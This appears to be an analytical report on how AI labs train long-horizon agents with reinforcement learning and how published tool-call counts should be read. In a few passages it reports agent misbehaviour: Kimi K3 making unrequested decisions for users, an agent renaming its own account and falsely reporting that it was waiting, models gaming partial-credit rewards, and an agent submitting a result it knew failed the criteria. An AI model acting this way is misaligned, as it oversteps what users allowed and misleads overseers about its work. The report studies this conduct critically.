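DeepSeek describes the computing system that ran the tasks in V4's specialist training. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, ranging from simple function calls to complete virtual machines. DeepSeek's account of this training does not give the number of tasks.

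Interruptions are a particular problem for long attempts. DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job for a more urgent one, and hardware sometimes fails. If the software restarted every interrupted attempt from scratch, short attempts would be more likely to finish, and the model would gradually learn to stop early. With a 1% chance of interruption each minute, 90% of 10-minute attempts would finish uninterrupted, but only 37% of 100-minute attempts would.

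To avoid this, the software saves each token as the model writes it and later resumes from the same place. The sandbox records every command and its result. After an interruption, it returns the saved results instead of running the commands again, which matters if a command has already changed or deleted something.

Moonshot has built similar infrastructure for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the model's reinforcement learning used 51 million sandboxes, each a small virtual machine. This is presumably a running total, so it isn't comparable with the number DeepSeek can run at once. Open Source For You reports that the software, AgentENV, is free for anyone to use and gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel.

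Z.ai has also published slime, the asynchronous training software it used for GLM-5. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports that slime made training much more efficient. The software helps other developers, but it doesn't reveal which tasks a company ran on it or how the company scored them.

### What Moonshot and NVIDIA have said about the training itself

Moonshot AI has described a fairly consistent approach since 2025. In *Kimi Researcher*, the company argued that imitation teaches a model habits tied to particular versions of its tools, while reinforcement learning lets it adapt as the tools change. Moonshot rewarded its model for correct solutions and trained it on whole trajectories. For *Kimi K2* (2025), it generated tool-use examples on a large scale, then applied reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it added joint reinforcement learning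 on text and images and the swarm training described earlier.

Kimi's developers disclose much less in the launch post for K2.6. They describe a run with more than 4,000 tool calls but not the training tasks, rewards or algorithm. Readers therefore can't tell from the post whether K2.6 attempted runs that long in training or generalized from shorter tasks.

In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI writes that training puts "particular emphasis on long-horizon, challenging tasks". The company says this emphasis causes a side effect it calls excessive proactiveness, in which K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises users who need firm limits to write them into the instructions.

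The explanation makes sense, because in a training task with no user to ask, a model that stops for clarification gets no reward, while one that guesses sometimes succeeds. But this is Moonshot's own diagnosis, and the company doesn't report testing it with an experiment that varied the emphasis on long tasks.

Moonshot trained K3 with its full reasoning history and warns that the model's output may become very unstable if a harness omits part of that history. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), presents reinforcement learning as a major part of post-training.

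NVIDIA reports using 21 verifiers, 37 datasets and about 1.2 million rollouts to train its open model Nemotron 3 Super. A verifier is the code or model that scores an attempt, and one verifier can serve several datasets. The 21 verifiers are therefore not comparable with DeepSeek's 1,827 synthetic environments, each of which has its own tools and checks.

The number of rollouts doesn't determine the number of tasks either. With 16 attempts per task, 1.2 million rollouts would cover 75,000 tasks once, and with 64 they would cover 18,750. Each rollout could also be anything from a single answer to a long chain of tool calls.

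NVIDIA advises other developers to start with a simple pass-or-fail reward and add partial credit only for real progress. It suggests checking 50 to 100 scored attempts by hand before training, because too much partial credit can teach a model to meet the scoring criteria without doing the task.

### What can open recipes show about closed models?

OpenAI's published descriptions share some features with these recipes, such as using both known answers and rubrics to train deep research. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has worked for more than 24 hours in internal use, but this doesn't establish how long the model's attempts lasted during training.

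| Model and source | Number of tasks or environments | Scoring | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, technical report | 85,267 tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 synthetic environments | Rules for reasoning and tool tasks, rubrics for general tasks | A version of GRPO |
| DeepSeek-V4, account of specialist training | Not given | Rules or tests where possible, otherwise rubrics with the model as judge | GRPO, then distillation |
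| K2-Horizon, overview and released code | Five specialist fields; code for generating tasks released | A verifier scores the outcome | Training code released |
| Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's guide | 37 datasets and 21 verifiers | Not given for individual tasks | Not named |
| Kimi K2.6, launch post | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI's deep research, announcement and system card | Not given | Known answers and rubrics, with a model as grader | "End-to-end" reinforcement learning, with no algorithm named |

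("Not given" applies only to the source in that row. A developer may have published more elsewhere.)

OpenAI has confirmed that it uses reinforcement learning with tools and scores the results in roughly the same ways. We can only infer that it also uses something like GRPO, has models write thousands of synthetic environments, or trains specialists and combines them. Inferring the same about Anthropic, Google or xAI would require support from those companies' own documents.

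It could easily be wrong, because DeepSeek replaced a stage of its training between V3.2 and V4, so even its earlier report is an unreliable guide to its current methods. DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team also combine their specialists differently, which suggests that several methods can produce a competitive model.

Closed developers may also have better training tasks. They could pay experts to build environments or learn from real work done in their products, whereas DeepSeek relied on public material and synthetic requests for V3.2. Some open recipes also depend on closed models. Song and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help design and program their environments. The developer of the strongest model can't get such help from a stronger one.

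The broad method is the safest thing to infer about closed models, because developers with very different resources all describe having a model attempt tasks in an environment, scoring the attempts and updating the model. The number of tasks and the length of training attempts are much less certain. Forecasters would most need those details to judge whether a closed model can sustain long runs because it practiced on equally long tasks or because it can go well beyond its training.

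## How long are the longest published chains, and what do the counts measure?

The largest count a developer has published for one task seems to be over 6,000 tool calls, which Z.ai reported for GLM-5.1 in April 2026. Published counts have grown a lot since late 2025, but they measure different things. Some come from a developer's best run, some are limits set by the harness, and others are totals across many sub-agents.

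Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, according to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. The *MiroThinker* figure of up to 600 calls dates from the same month. In April 2026, Kimi's developers described two long coding runs by K2.6. In one, K2.6 made a small language model run faster on a Mac. In the other, it sped up exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buyers and sellers on a financial exchange. GLM-5.1 set its record on a task reported by VentureBeat, where it was asked to speed up a vector database, a system that finds similar entries in a large dataset.

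Later claims cover a wider range of work. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a kernel, a small program that runs on an accelerator chip, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. Moonshot AI had Kimi K3 produce an interactive report on 42 years of the AI chip industry. Outsiders ran the other two tests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model play the puzzle game from start to finish. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol spent 24 hours trying to grow a small app business.

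| Date | System and task | Published length | Seconds per call | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | K2 Thinking, no single task | 200–300 calls | – | Moonshot AI | General claim; top of the range equals a step cap |
| November 2025 | MiroThinker v1.0, web research | Up to 600 calls | – | *MiroThinker* | Step cap |
| Early 2026 | K2.5, 100 sub-agents | 1,500 steps | – | Kimi | Parallel total |
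| April 2026 | K2.6, 300 sub-agents | 4,000 steps | – | Kimi | Parallel total |
| April 2026 | K2.6, language model on a Mac | Over 4,000 calls in over 12 hours | 11 | Kimi | Developer's showcase |
| April 2026 | K2.6, exchange-core | Over 1,000 calls in 13 hours | 47 | Kimi | Developer's showcase |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1, vector database | Over 6,000 calls | – | VentureBeat | Developer's showcase, usual cap removed |
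| 2026, after K2.6 | Qwen3.7-Max, kernel | 1,158 calls in about 35 hours | 109 | The Decoder | Developer's showcase |
| July 2026 | K3, industry report | Over 3,900 searches, page fetches and data pulls | – | Moonshot AI | Developer's showcase |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, app business | 1,129 calls in 24 hours | 77 | Bottleneck Labs | Outside test with a time limit |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Portal | 3,336 calls in about 24 hours | 26 | Tom's Hardware | Outside run |

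(A dash means that the source gives no duration for the count. The seconds are averages, calculated from the rounded figures.)

### When the harness sets the number

The top of K2 Thinking's range, 300 calls, matches a limit in Moonshot's own tests. According to a footnote in the announcement, the harness stopped each search task after 300 steps and each question from Humanity's Last Exam after 120. At one call per step, no search attempt could have exceeded 300 calls. MiroThinker's figure is even more clearly a limit, because its developers set the maximum number of steps to 600 in every benchmark test. They call this a significant leap from earlier open-source models, which they put at fewer than 100 calls, but it shows only how long a run was allowed to continue.

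The advertised length of a chain can easily be just the cap on tool calls. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions with a cap of 300 calls, and 1% of the attempts get stuck in a loop. Those ten attempts will reach the cap, so the developer can truthfully write "up to 300 calls" even if every successful attempt took fewer than 50.

Caps also depend on the benchmark. Moonshot allowed K3 100 steps on MCP Atlas in July 2026, a third of what it had allowed K2 Thinking on search tasks eight months earlier. The lower cap does not show that Moonshot's models got worse. Z.ai allowed GLM-5.1 up to 1,200 steps per problem on KernelBench, a test of writing faster code for graphics chips. Moonshot also reduced the number of tool-call steps in its website's chat mode to keep it fast, so K2 Thinking produced shorter chains there.

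GLM-5.1 could make 6,000 calls only because Z.ai removed a cap. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* (Zhipu AI is another name for Z.ai), the standard version of the test has 50 rounds, but Z.ai allowed unlimited attempts and let the model choose when to submit a new version. GLM-5.1 went through 655 iterations, with about nine calls in each. If a round is the same as an iteration, the standard test would have ended after about 460 calls. VentureBeat describes the limit as 50 turns, and if a turn is a single step, the test could have ended after as few as 50 calls. The count also depends on the model, since GLM-5.1 could have stopped early. But even a better model would have made far fewer calls under the standard limit.

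### From a file listing to a two-hour job

Four thousand calls in 12 hours is an average of one every 10.8 seconds (43,200/4,000), which has to cover the model's reasoning, writing the request and running the tool. Most of K2.6's calls on the Mac task must have been quick, such as listing the files in a folder, reading part of a program or changing a few lines. Some could have been much slower. If 100 calls took three minutes each, they would have taken five hours in total, leaving about 6.5 seconds for each of the other 3,900.

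Qwen3.7-Max worked almost three times as long as K2.6 did on the Mac task but made less than a third as many calls. We can't tell from this which model did more. Qwen's task involved compiling and timing kernels on a chip, which may have taken longer per call.

At the other extreme, Vulcan Veil (2026), a small company that sells an AI workbench for analysts, lets its assistant start Python programs that run in the background for up to two hours each. A model working at K2.6's rate on the Mac task would make about 670 calls in two hours.

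A model that writes scripts can therefore do the same work with far fewer calls. Suppose it has to test 20 settings of a program, and each test takes three minutes. If it starts every test separately and opens each result, it makes 40 calls. If it writes one script that runs all 20 tests and saves the results in a table, it needs one call to run the script and another to read the table. Both methods involve an hour of testing, but the first produces a chain 20 times longer.

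The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a feature called Programmatic Tool Calling, which lets the model "compose and run JavaScript that orchestrates tool calls". This raises the same counting problem as Search-o1, since a script that makes 50 searches counts as one request from the model. As models get better at scripting, the number of requests could fall even as the models do more work.

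Hard problems don't always need many calls. Moonshot illustrates K2 Thinking's "long-horizon problem solving" with a PhD-level mathematics problem that took 23 reasoning steps and tool calls, about a tenth of the number in Moonshot's headline claim.

A run's duration is no easier to interpret than its number of calls. In the Portal run, the game stayed paused while Astra thought, and each call could send a sequence of moves. The video lasts about two hours with the thinking and pauses cut out, so the average call produced roughly two seconds of play. The other 22 hours mostly reflect the model's speed, so faster hardware would have shortened them without changing the number of calls.

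Agents can also spend hours doing nothing. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs reports giving seven models a computer and $300 each and leaving them to make money for 72 hours. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Kimi's developers report that a K2.6 agent handled monitoring and incidents for five days, but they don't give a call count, and monitoring may involve a lot of waiting. K3's longest showcase, a 48-hour chip design, has no call count either. It would have taken about 16,000 calls at the rate of K2.6's Mac run, but about 1,600 at the rate of Qwen's kernel run.

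Some calls are necessary only because earlier ones went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. In their main example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where some code was, then copy the code and start a server.

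The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or one every 13 seconds, close to K2.6's rate on the Mac task. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The MiroThinker paper reports a milder version of this problem. Its model called tools more often after reinforcement learning, but some of the calls were redundant or added little.

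### Repeated rounds and parallel work

In several of the longest chains, the model repeatedly tries to improve one thing by changing some code and measuring the result. The developers count rounds differently. K2.6's 14 iterations on the Mac task averaged about 286 calls each, while GLM-5.1's averaged nine. Qwen3.7-Max ran 432 kernel tests, or one for every 2.7 calls, and K3's industry report took more than 120 rounds, with about 33 searches, fetches or data pulls in each.

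A task like this can go on for as long as the developer is willing to pay, since there is nearly always another change to try. It also requires the model to remember less than its length suggests. The best version so far is saved in a file and the test shows how fast it is, so the model can begin round 600 without knowing much about round 20, though it helps to remember which ideas have failed. A task in which call 6,000 depends on a detail found at call 10 would be a much harder test of sustained work. Wang and colleagues accordingly define a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends substantially on keeping track of information, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions, with no minimum number of steps.

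The step counts for sub-agents are totals across all the sub-agents in a run. K2.5's 1,500 steps across 100 sub-agents average 15 each, and K2.6's 4,000 steps across 300 average about 13, ignoring the coordinator's own steps. In one of Kimi's examples, K2.6 created 100 sub-agents to match a user's CV to 100 jobs and write a customised résumé for each, so the total grows with the number of jobs rather than their difficulty.

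The 3,900 requests for K3's industry report may also include parallel work. Moonshot does not say whether one agent made them all, and another example in the same announcement used more than 20 sub-agents at once.

### Why the counts don't form a trend line

VentureBeat quotes a post by a leader at Z.ai, who wrote that agents "could do about 20 steps by the end of last year" and that GLM-5.1 could do 1,700. He said autonomous working time may be "the most important curve after scaling laws". An increase from 20 steps to 1,700 in three or four months would mean the number doubled every two to three weeks.

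His starting point of 20 steps conflicts with the table, since two developers had already claimed hundreds of calls in November 2025. That number is plausible for an ordinary task, as K2 Thinking's mathematics problem shows, but then he is comparing an ordinary task with a record. It's also unclear how the 1,700 steps relate to GLM-5.1's 6,000 calls, because the quoted post doesn't name a task. They could describe the same run if each step held 3.5 calls on average.

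Other choices of starting point give very different results:

- From o3's reported 600 calls in April 2025 to GLM-5.1's 6,000 a year later, chain length doubled about every three and a half months.
- From K2 Thinking's 300 calls to GLM-5.1's 6,000, it doubled about every five weeks.
- From GLM-5.1's 6,000 calls to Astra's 3,336 in September 2026, it fell by almost half.

The last comparison is not evidence that models got worse, because Portal and a vector database are different tasks run by different people. The same objection applies to the first two comparisons.

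Developers choose which runs to publish, which makes the records still harder to compare. Kimi's developers don't say how many long runs they tried before choosing two to describe. If each long run had only a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer who tried 60 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Published runs should therefore improve with more attempts as well as with more capable models.

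Readers can also mistake one good run for normal performance. Yicai Global (2026) reported that K2.6 "supports up to 13 hours of continuous coding", a figure that seems to come from the single exchange-core run. Agent Community's newsletter *From Chatbots to Autonomous Workers* (2026) reports that K3 takes 83 turns and nearly an hour on complex tasks. It doesn't name its source, so this is weak evidence. If the turn count is roughly right, K3's industry report took dozens of times as many calls as a typical complex task.

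### Has anyone repeated the runs independently?

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the GLM-5.1 or Kimi runs. When GLM-5.1 was released, The Decoder noted that Z.ai had run all three demonstrations internally and that no independent evaluations existed. VentureBeat mentions an independent audit that checked the KernelBench solutions for cheating, but does not name the auditor. An audit like this can show that the finished code is legitimate, but not how many other runs failed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* raises the same concern about Alibaba's claim, which rests on an internal test.

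The closest thing to an outside check of GLM-5.1 and K2.6 is a test by a competitor, Alibaba's Qwen team, which gave both models the same kernel task as Qwen3.7-Max. The team reported speedups of 10 times for Qwen3.7-Max, 7.3 times for GLM-5.1 and 5 times for K2.6. Both rivals could evidently make progress on a long task that their own developers hadn't chosen. But Alibaba designed the task and had an interest in the result, and The Decoder gives no call counts for the rivals. The harness also ended a session after five consecutive rounds without a tool call, so a model that spent five rounds summarising its progress could have had its chain cut short.

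The two outside runs in the table are better evidence that chains of more than a thousand calls are real, because neither OpenAI nor a competitor conducted them. Astra finished Portal, while GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,129 calls, 908 of them shell commands, and brought in no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs says Sol spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. CozyBlaze has published the software for the Portal run, so others can repeat it, but warns against treating it as a benchmark.

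GLM-5.1 and K2.6 should be easier to check than o3 was, because their developers have released the weights. An outside group would still need the same task files, harness and limits, and enough hardware to run many attempts.

### What a useful report would contain

To show how well a model handles long chains, a developer could publish the number of attempts at each length and how many succeeded. The following invented example covers 100 attempts with a cap of 1,000 calls.

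| Calls made | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 51–200 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 201–999 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 1,000 (stopped by the cap) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The table shows that most attempts took 50 calls or fewer and that every attempt that reached the cap failed, yet the developer could accurately advertise this model as making "up to 1,000 tool calls". The table also includes the 34 failures, which a showcase would leave out. Readers could see how often long attempts worked, although a falling success rate would not prove that length caused the failures, because harder tasks tend to need more calls.

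The report should also describe the harness, including what it counts as a call, how it manages context and when it ends a run. It should count work by sub-agents separately and preferably give the length of the longest path through the work, which Moonshot already calculates when it trains its swarm. It should also disclose any human help, because a 12-hour run with three corrections from an engineer is much less autonomous than one with none.

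Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Reports of failed runs should therefore give causes as well as counts, since counting these 26 simply as reasoning failures would misrepresent the model.

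Developers could collect most of this information automatically. The harness that Karten and colleagues built already logs tool calls, retries, human interventions, test results, and the limits on steps, tokens and time. It also adds the sub-agents' usage to the coordinator's and separates harness failures from model failures.

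## Do longer chains give better results, or do errors accumulate?

Extra tool calls help when they bring in information the model lacks or let it correct a mistake, and they hurt when the model repeats itself or builds on something false. Few published comparisons separate these effects, because the systems with longer chains usually also had better training, more computation or harder questions.

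### Did longer chains make MiroThinker better?

*MiroThinker* makes the most explicit case for longer chains. It argues that a model's research ability improves as the model uses tools more often and in longer sequences, much as it improves with model size and context length. The paper calls this interactive scaling.

The evidence comes from two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter model, one trained only with supervised fine-tuning and the other trained further with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on whether the answer was correct, with a penalty for breaking the required format, so it didn't directly encourage longer attempts. On four benchmarks, including BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, the version trained with reinforcement learning made substantially longer attempts and scored 8 to 10 points higher on average.

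This doesn't show that the extra calls caused the gain. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write better queries, read results more carefully and stop at a better moment, and each of these could raise the score at any chain length. Training also includes a stage between the two versions in which the model learns from pairs of right and wrong trajectories, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain. Two versions also give only two points per benchmark, too few to establish the developers' claim that performance improves "predictably" with length.

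A better test would keep the model fixed and vary only the limit on tool calls. If the reinforcement-trained version answered 40% of questions correctly with a limit of 50 calls, 44% with 100 and 48% with 400, some of its correct answers would depend on the later calls. If it already reached 48% with a limit of 50, the longer attempts would be a side effect of training.

### Acting again or thinking longer

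Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, come closer to such a test because they kept the model the same and changed how it used its tokens. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a sample of 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. Most tasks need about six steps, and the model was allowed up to 30. When it reasoned briefly before each action, it completed 23.8% of the tasks.

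The researchers then tried three ways of using more tokens:

- **Checking again.** When the model declared the task finished, a prompt asked it to reconsider, and it could take further actions. The researchers repeated this up to several times.
- **Thinking longer.** Before each action, a prompt told the model to wait and think again, between one and four times.
- **Voting.** The model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and the harness took the most common one.

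Checking again raised the success rate to at least 28%. The other two methods gained less than three points for an equivalent amount of computation, and thinking longer levelled off at around 26%. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that another action can reveal new information about the website, while more reasoning only rearranges what the model already has. In one example, the model found the address it was supposed to change and reported the task as done, although it had only displayed the address. When asked to check, it detected the mistake and edited the address.

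The explanation is plausible, but the gain is only two or three extra tasks out of 62. Besides adding steps, checking again intervenes just when the model is about to stop too early. A model that often stops too early will benefit more from that than from extra thought spread over every step. After too many checks, the model sometimes abandoned correct answers, and its success rate fell.

### GLM-5.1 had a bigger budget

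GLM-5.1's database run produced a much larger gain. Z.ai reports that the best result within 50 turns was 3,547 queries per second, by another model. GLM-5.1 reached 21,500, about six times as many, over more than 6,000 calls. If the figures are accurate, a model can still find improvements to a program after thousands of calls.

The two published figures are weak evidence of which model is better, because the models had very different budgets. A fair comparison would test each model both with a 50-turn limit and with no limit. Suppose GLM-5.1 would have reached 3,000 queries per second in 50 turns, and the other model would have reached 25,000 with no limit. The published figures would be the same, but the other model would be better at both lengths.

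Mistakes also do unusually little harm in this task. The model can always return to its best version so far, so a mistake only wastes time. Even if nine iterations in ten had broken the program, the run could still have ended with a record. An agent that sends emails or changes customer accounts can't discard its failures this way.

### Better results with fewer steps

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, published four months after the first MiroThinker paper, qualifies that paper's claim. It states that making trajectories longer "does not reliably improve performance" by itself, and argues that if the individual steps are inaccurate, a longer attempt accumulates noise and carries earlier mistakes forward.

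They support this with two 30-billion-parameter models, MiroThinker-1.5 and 1.7-mini. Across five benchmarks, 1.7-mini performed 16.7% better on average with 43% fewer steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, it performed 17.4% better with 61.6% fewer steps. The performance gains seem to be relative. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026), a technical report on a competing search agent, lists BrowseComp scores of 56.1 for the older model and 67.9 for the newer one, a gain of 11.8 points, or 21%.

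This comparison has the same weakness as the one for interactive scaling, but in the opposite direction. The team had added a training stage in which the model practises single steps, such as writing a plan and a first tool call from the question alone, or improving one piece of reasoning from the middle of a successful attempt. The smaller model also learned from a stronger model's preferences. These changes probably made the attempts shorter, since a model that searches well finds the answer sooner.

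The two MiroThinker results are therefore compatible. A better model needs fewer calls for a question it could already answer, but it may make more calls on harder questions where its predecessor stopped without an answer. The average number of calls can rise or fall, depending on the mix of questions and on how the developers trained the model to stop.

The team's larger system, MiroThinker-H1, adds explicit checking. One component, the local verifier, prompts the model to explore alternatives and gather feedback during the attempt instead of taking the first option it generates. The team tested it on 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 frequently got wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211.

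Most of the saved steps probably came from avoiding restarts. The harness allows 300 steps per attempt on this benchmark and up to five restarts, so 1,185 steps equal almost four full attempts. A system that answers on the first attempt doesn't need the others. The choice of questions also favors the new system. If MiroThinker-1.7 missed some of them through bad luck, almost any second system would do better on those.

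Another component, the global verifier, reviews the collected evidence and makes the model continue or try again if the evidence is insufficient. With both kinds of checking, MiroThinker-H1's score on BrowseComp still rose with more computation, from 85.9% at 16 times the base amount to 88.2% at 64 times. That is a gain of 2.3 points for four times the computation.

### Too short and too long

Huawei's team also reports that performance doesn't rise steadily with length. Attempts that are too short end before the model has enough evidence, while overly long ones tend to repeat themselves. The team found that many training attempts that overran the context window did so because of repetitive searches that produced little, not because a tool had failed.

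The team responded by adding a reward for length. With a cap of 100 steps, an attempt of 20 to 70 steps gets the full length reward of 1. An attempt of 15 or 75 steps gets 0.5, one of 5 steps gets −0.75, and one that reaches the cap gets −1. The software multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for a correct answer.

During reinforcement learning, the number of tool calls fell sharply and then levelled off, while the reward rose. The model could have raised its reward by cutting 90-step attempts to 70 steps without answering any more questions, so the higher reward doesn't show that shorter attempts were better.

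On BrowseComp, the finished model averaged 37.6 steps, compared with 34.1 for the original Qwen3.5-27B. The median stayed at 20, but the 90th percentile, the length that only one attempt in ten exceeds, rose from 81 to about 99. So the model took about as many steps as before on typical questions and more on a minority of them. It scored 70.1%, compared with 61.0% for the original, though the lower figure comes from the original model's official report, which may have used a different harness.

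Shen and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Gemma 3 12B with different step limits. They tested the model on WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on 13 real websites.

| Step limit during training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| 10 | 59.1% |
| 30 | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

With a fixed limit of 30, the model began to explore aimlessly and ended up performing worse than before training. A smaller WebArena experiment with a limit of 20 suggests why. The model at first associated going back and trying random links with success, because some successful attempts had included these actions. The training method made this shared-credit problem worse by discarding failed attempts. GRPO, which also learns from failures, might have worked better with the higher limit.

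Raising the limit in stages worked best, as it did for Xi and colleagues. The model's attempts got shorter at first, while it learned to finish simple tasks, then longer once the limit was higher. It also backtracked and started new searches more often, and wrote less reasoning at each step.

The extra exploration didn't help everywhere. Success rose with training from 25.7% to 57.1% on a recipe site but fell from 54.8% to 45.2% on GitHub, apparently because the model left the site to search the web when GitHub's own filters would have been more useful. These figures are rather noisy, since there were about 33 tasks per site. Longer chains also don't ensure that the model acts on what it finds. For a task that asked for a repository from 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

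### How quickly would errors accumulate?

In the simplest model of error accumulation, each call succeeds with probability $p$, one failure ruins the whole attempt, and the calls don't affect each other. The probability that a chain of $n$ calls succeeds is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

The length at which the chain has a 50% chance of success is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$. Small differences in $p$ matter enormously.

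| Success rate per call | 50 calls | 300 calls | 4,000 calls | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 5% | Almost 0% | 69 calls |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 693 calls |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 97% | 67% | 6,931 calls |

Raising accuracy per call from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible chain about ten times longer, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single calls. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is named for this illusion, and it measures how well standard models and reasoning models carry out a long synthetic task. With a synthetic task, an experimenter can add more steps without making each step harder. In most real tasks, length and difficulty rise together, so a lower success rate on long tasks doesn't necessarily come from accumulated errors.

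The formula also gives a rough check on the longest published runs. To have an even chance of completing 4,000 calls, a model could make only one fatal error in about 5,800 calls. Current models make ordinary mistakes far more often than that. Nong and colleagues measured a 2% rate of failed calls after training. If every failed call had been fatal, only a third of 55-call attempts would have finished. But almost all of their model's attempts ended in a valid answer, though not always a correct one.

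### Errors that the model can repair

A model can recover from most mistakes if it notices them. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of calls. If it never repairs any, it has a 5% chance of completing a 300-call task. If it repairs 90% of them, only one call in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the chance rises to 74%. With a repair rate of 99%, it rises to 97%.

Repairs also lengthen the chain. The model in this example makes about three mistakes in 300 calls, so if each repair takes five extra calls, the whole task takes about 315. A model that never detects its mistakes finishes in 300 calls and usually fails. The longer chain gives the better result here, but only because the extra calls repair mistakes. If the model instead needs 50 calls for each repair, or tries the same repair repeatedly, a long chain is a sign that the repairs are going badly.

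Whether errors accumulate depends a lot on how easily the model can notice them. A program that crashes returns an error message, and a test suite shows which tests failed, but an outdated figure in a search result looks exactly like a correct one. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a persistent survival world, most of the tested systems eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse when a task required preparation over several stages, or attention to a detail they had read early on, and nothing reminded them of it.

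The agents were especially likely to leave out small steps at the end of a task. A progress counter seemed to keep them focused during a long, repetitive stage, but afterward they might overlook a final step that had no counter. Better memory or a simple checklist in the harness might help.

The environment can also change during a long attempt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the failures of AI agents, gives examples such as unexpected pop-up windows, unstable servers and changes to a database's structure. A model that planned correctly at call 10 may be relying on outdated information at call 200. These changes often cause no immediate error, so they affect later calls before the model has any reason to check.

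### When one mistake leads to others

The formula $p^n$ also assumes that mistakes are spread randomly over the calls. In practice, one mistake can cause many others. If a model identifies the wrong company at call 20, it may spend the next 280 calls researching that company and give a wrong answer, even though every search works and every page loads.

Because mistakes cluster in this way, the average error rate per call is a poor guide to how many attempts succeed. If 100 attempts of 300 calls each have mistakes in 1% of calls, there are 300 mistakes in total. If those mistakes are independent, only about five attempts will have none. But if each initial mistake misleads the model and produces a run of 50 mistakes, there are only six runs, so at least 94 attempts will have none.

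Clustering doesn't make mistakes harmless, of course. It means that a few early decisions can determine the outcome, and that checking those decisions may be worth more than making every later call slightly more reliable. (Some forecasters use a similar formula with a constant failure rate per minute of human working time, the unit of METR's time horizons, and it has to deal with the same complications.)

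Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, looked for decisive mistakes in a pilot study of long tool-use tasks. Success dropped sharply as the number of required calls rose. The researchers then went back a few steps in failed attempts and checked whether the model could still recover. They found that 95% of the attempts were still unrecoverable from one step back, and 76% from four steps back.

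Li and colleagues conclude that feedback on the final result often comes too late to guide the decision that caused the failure. That seems right, but their figures don't show that early mistakes are especially harmful. Suppose an attempt has 13.5 calls, the average on one of their benchmarks, and the fatal mistake is equally likely at any of them. Going back one step would then undo 7% of the fatal mistakes, and going back four would undo 30%. The measured recovery rates are only slightly lower, at 5% and 24%. The model may also have been unable to do some of the tasks at all, and these would count as unrecoverable however far back it went.

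More worryingly, they also found that at 49% of the points where they could compare several next tools in the same context, the model preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative. If there were usually two options, the model chose little better than chance. It may do much better on routine calls, since a comparison requires attempts that used different tools, which presumably happens when the right choice is less obvious.

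To improve these choices, Li and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how likely each possible call is to lead to success. The main model proposes several calls, the second model scores them, and the harness executes only the highest-scoring one. The scores also serve as a process reward in training. Across three benchmarks and two small models, the full method achieved an average success rate of 49.7%, compared with 43.7% without the second model's guidance when generating attempts. Better individual choices raised success without requiring longer chains.

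### Do agents get worse as a run goes on?

A model can also do worse late in a run because its context has filled with old material. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding assistant that runs for tens of hours. Compaction kept it within its context window, but after a few hours it became less active and often fell into idle loops. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompts the assistant to update its memory files, which the next session can read.

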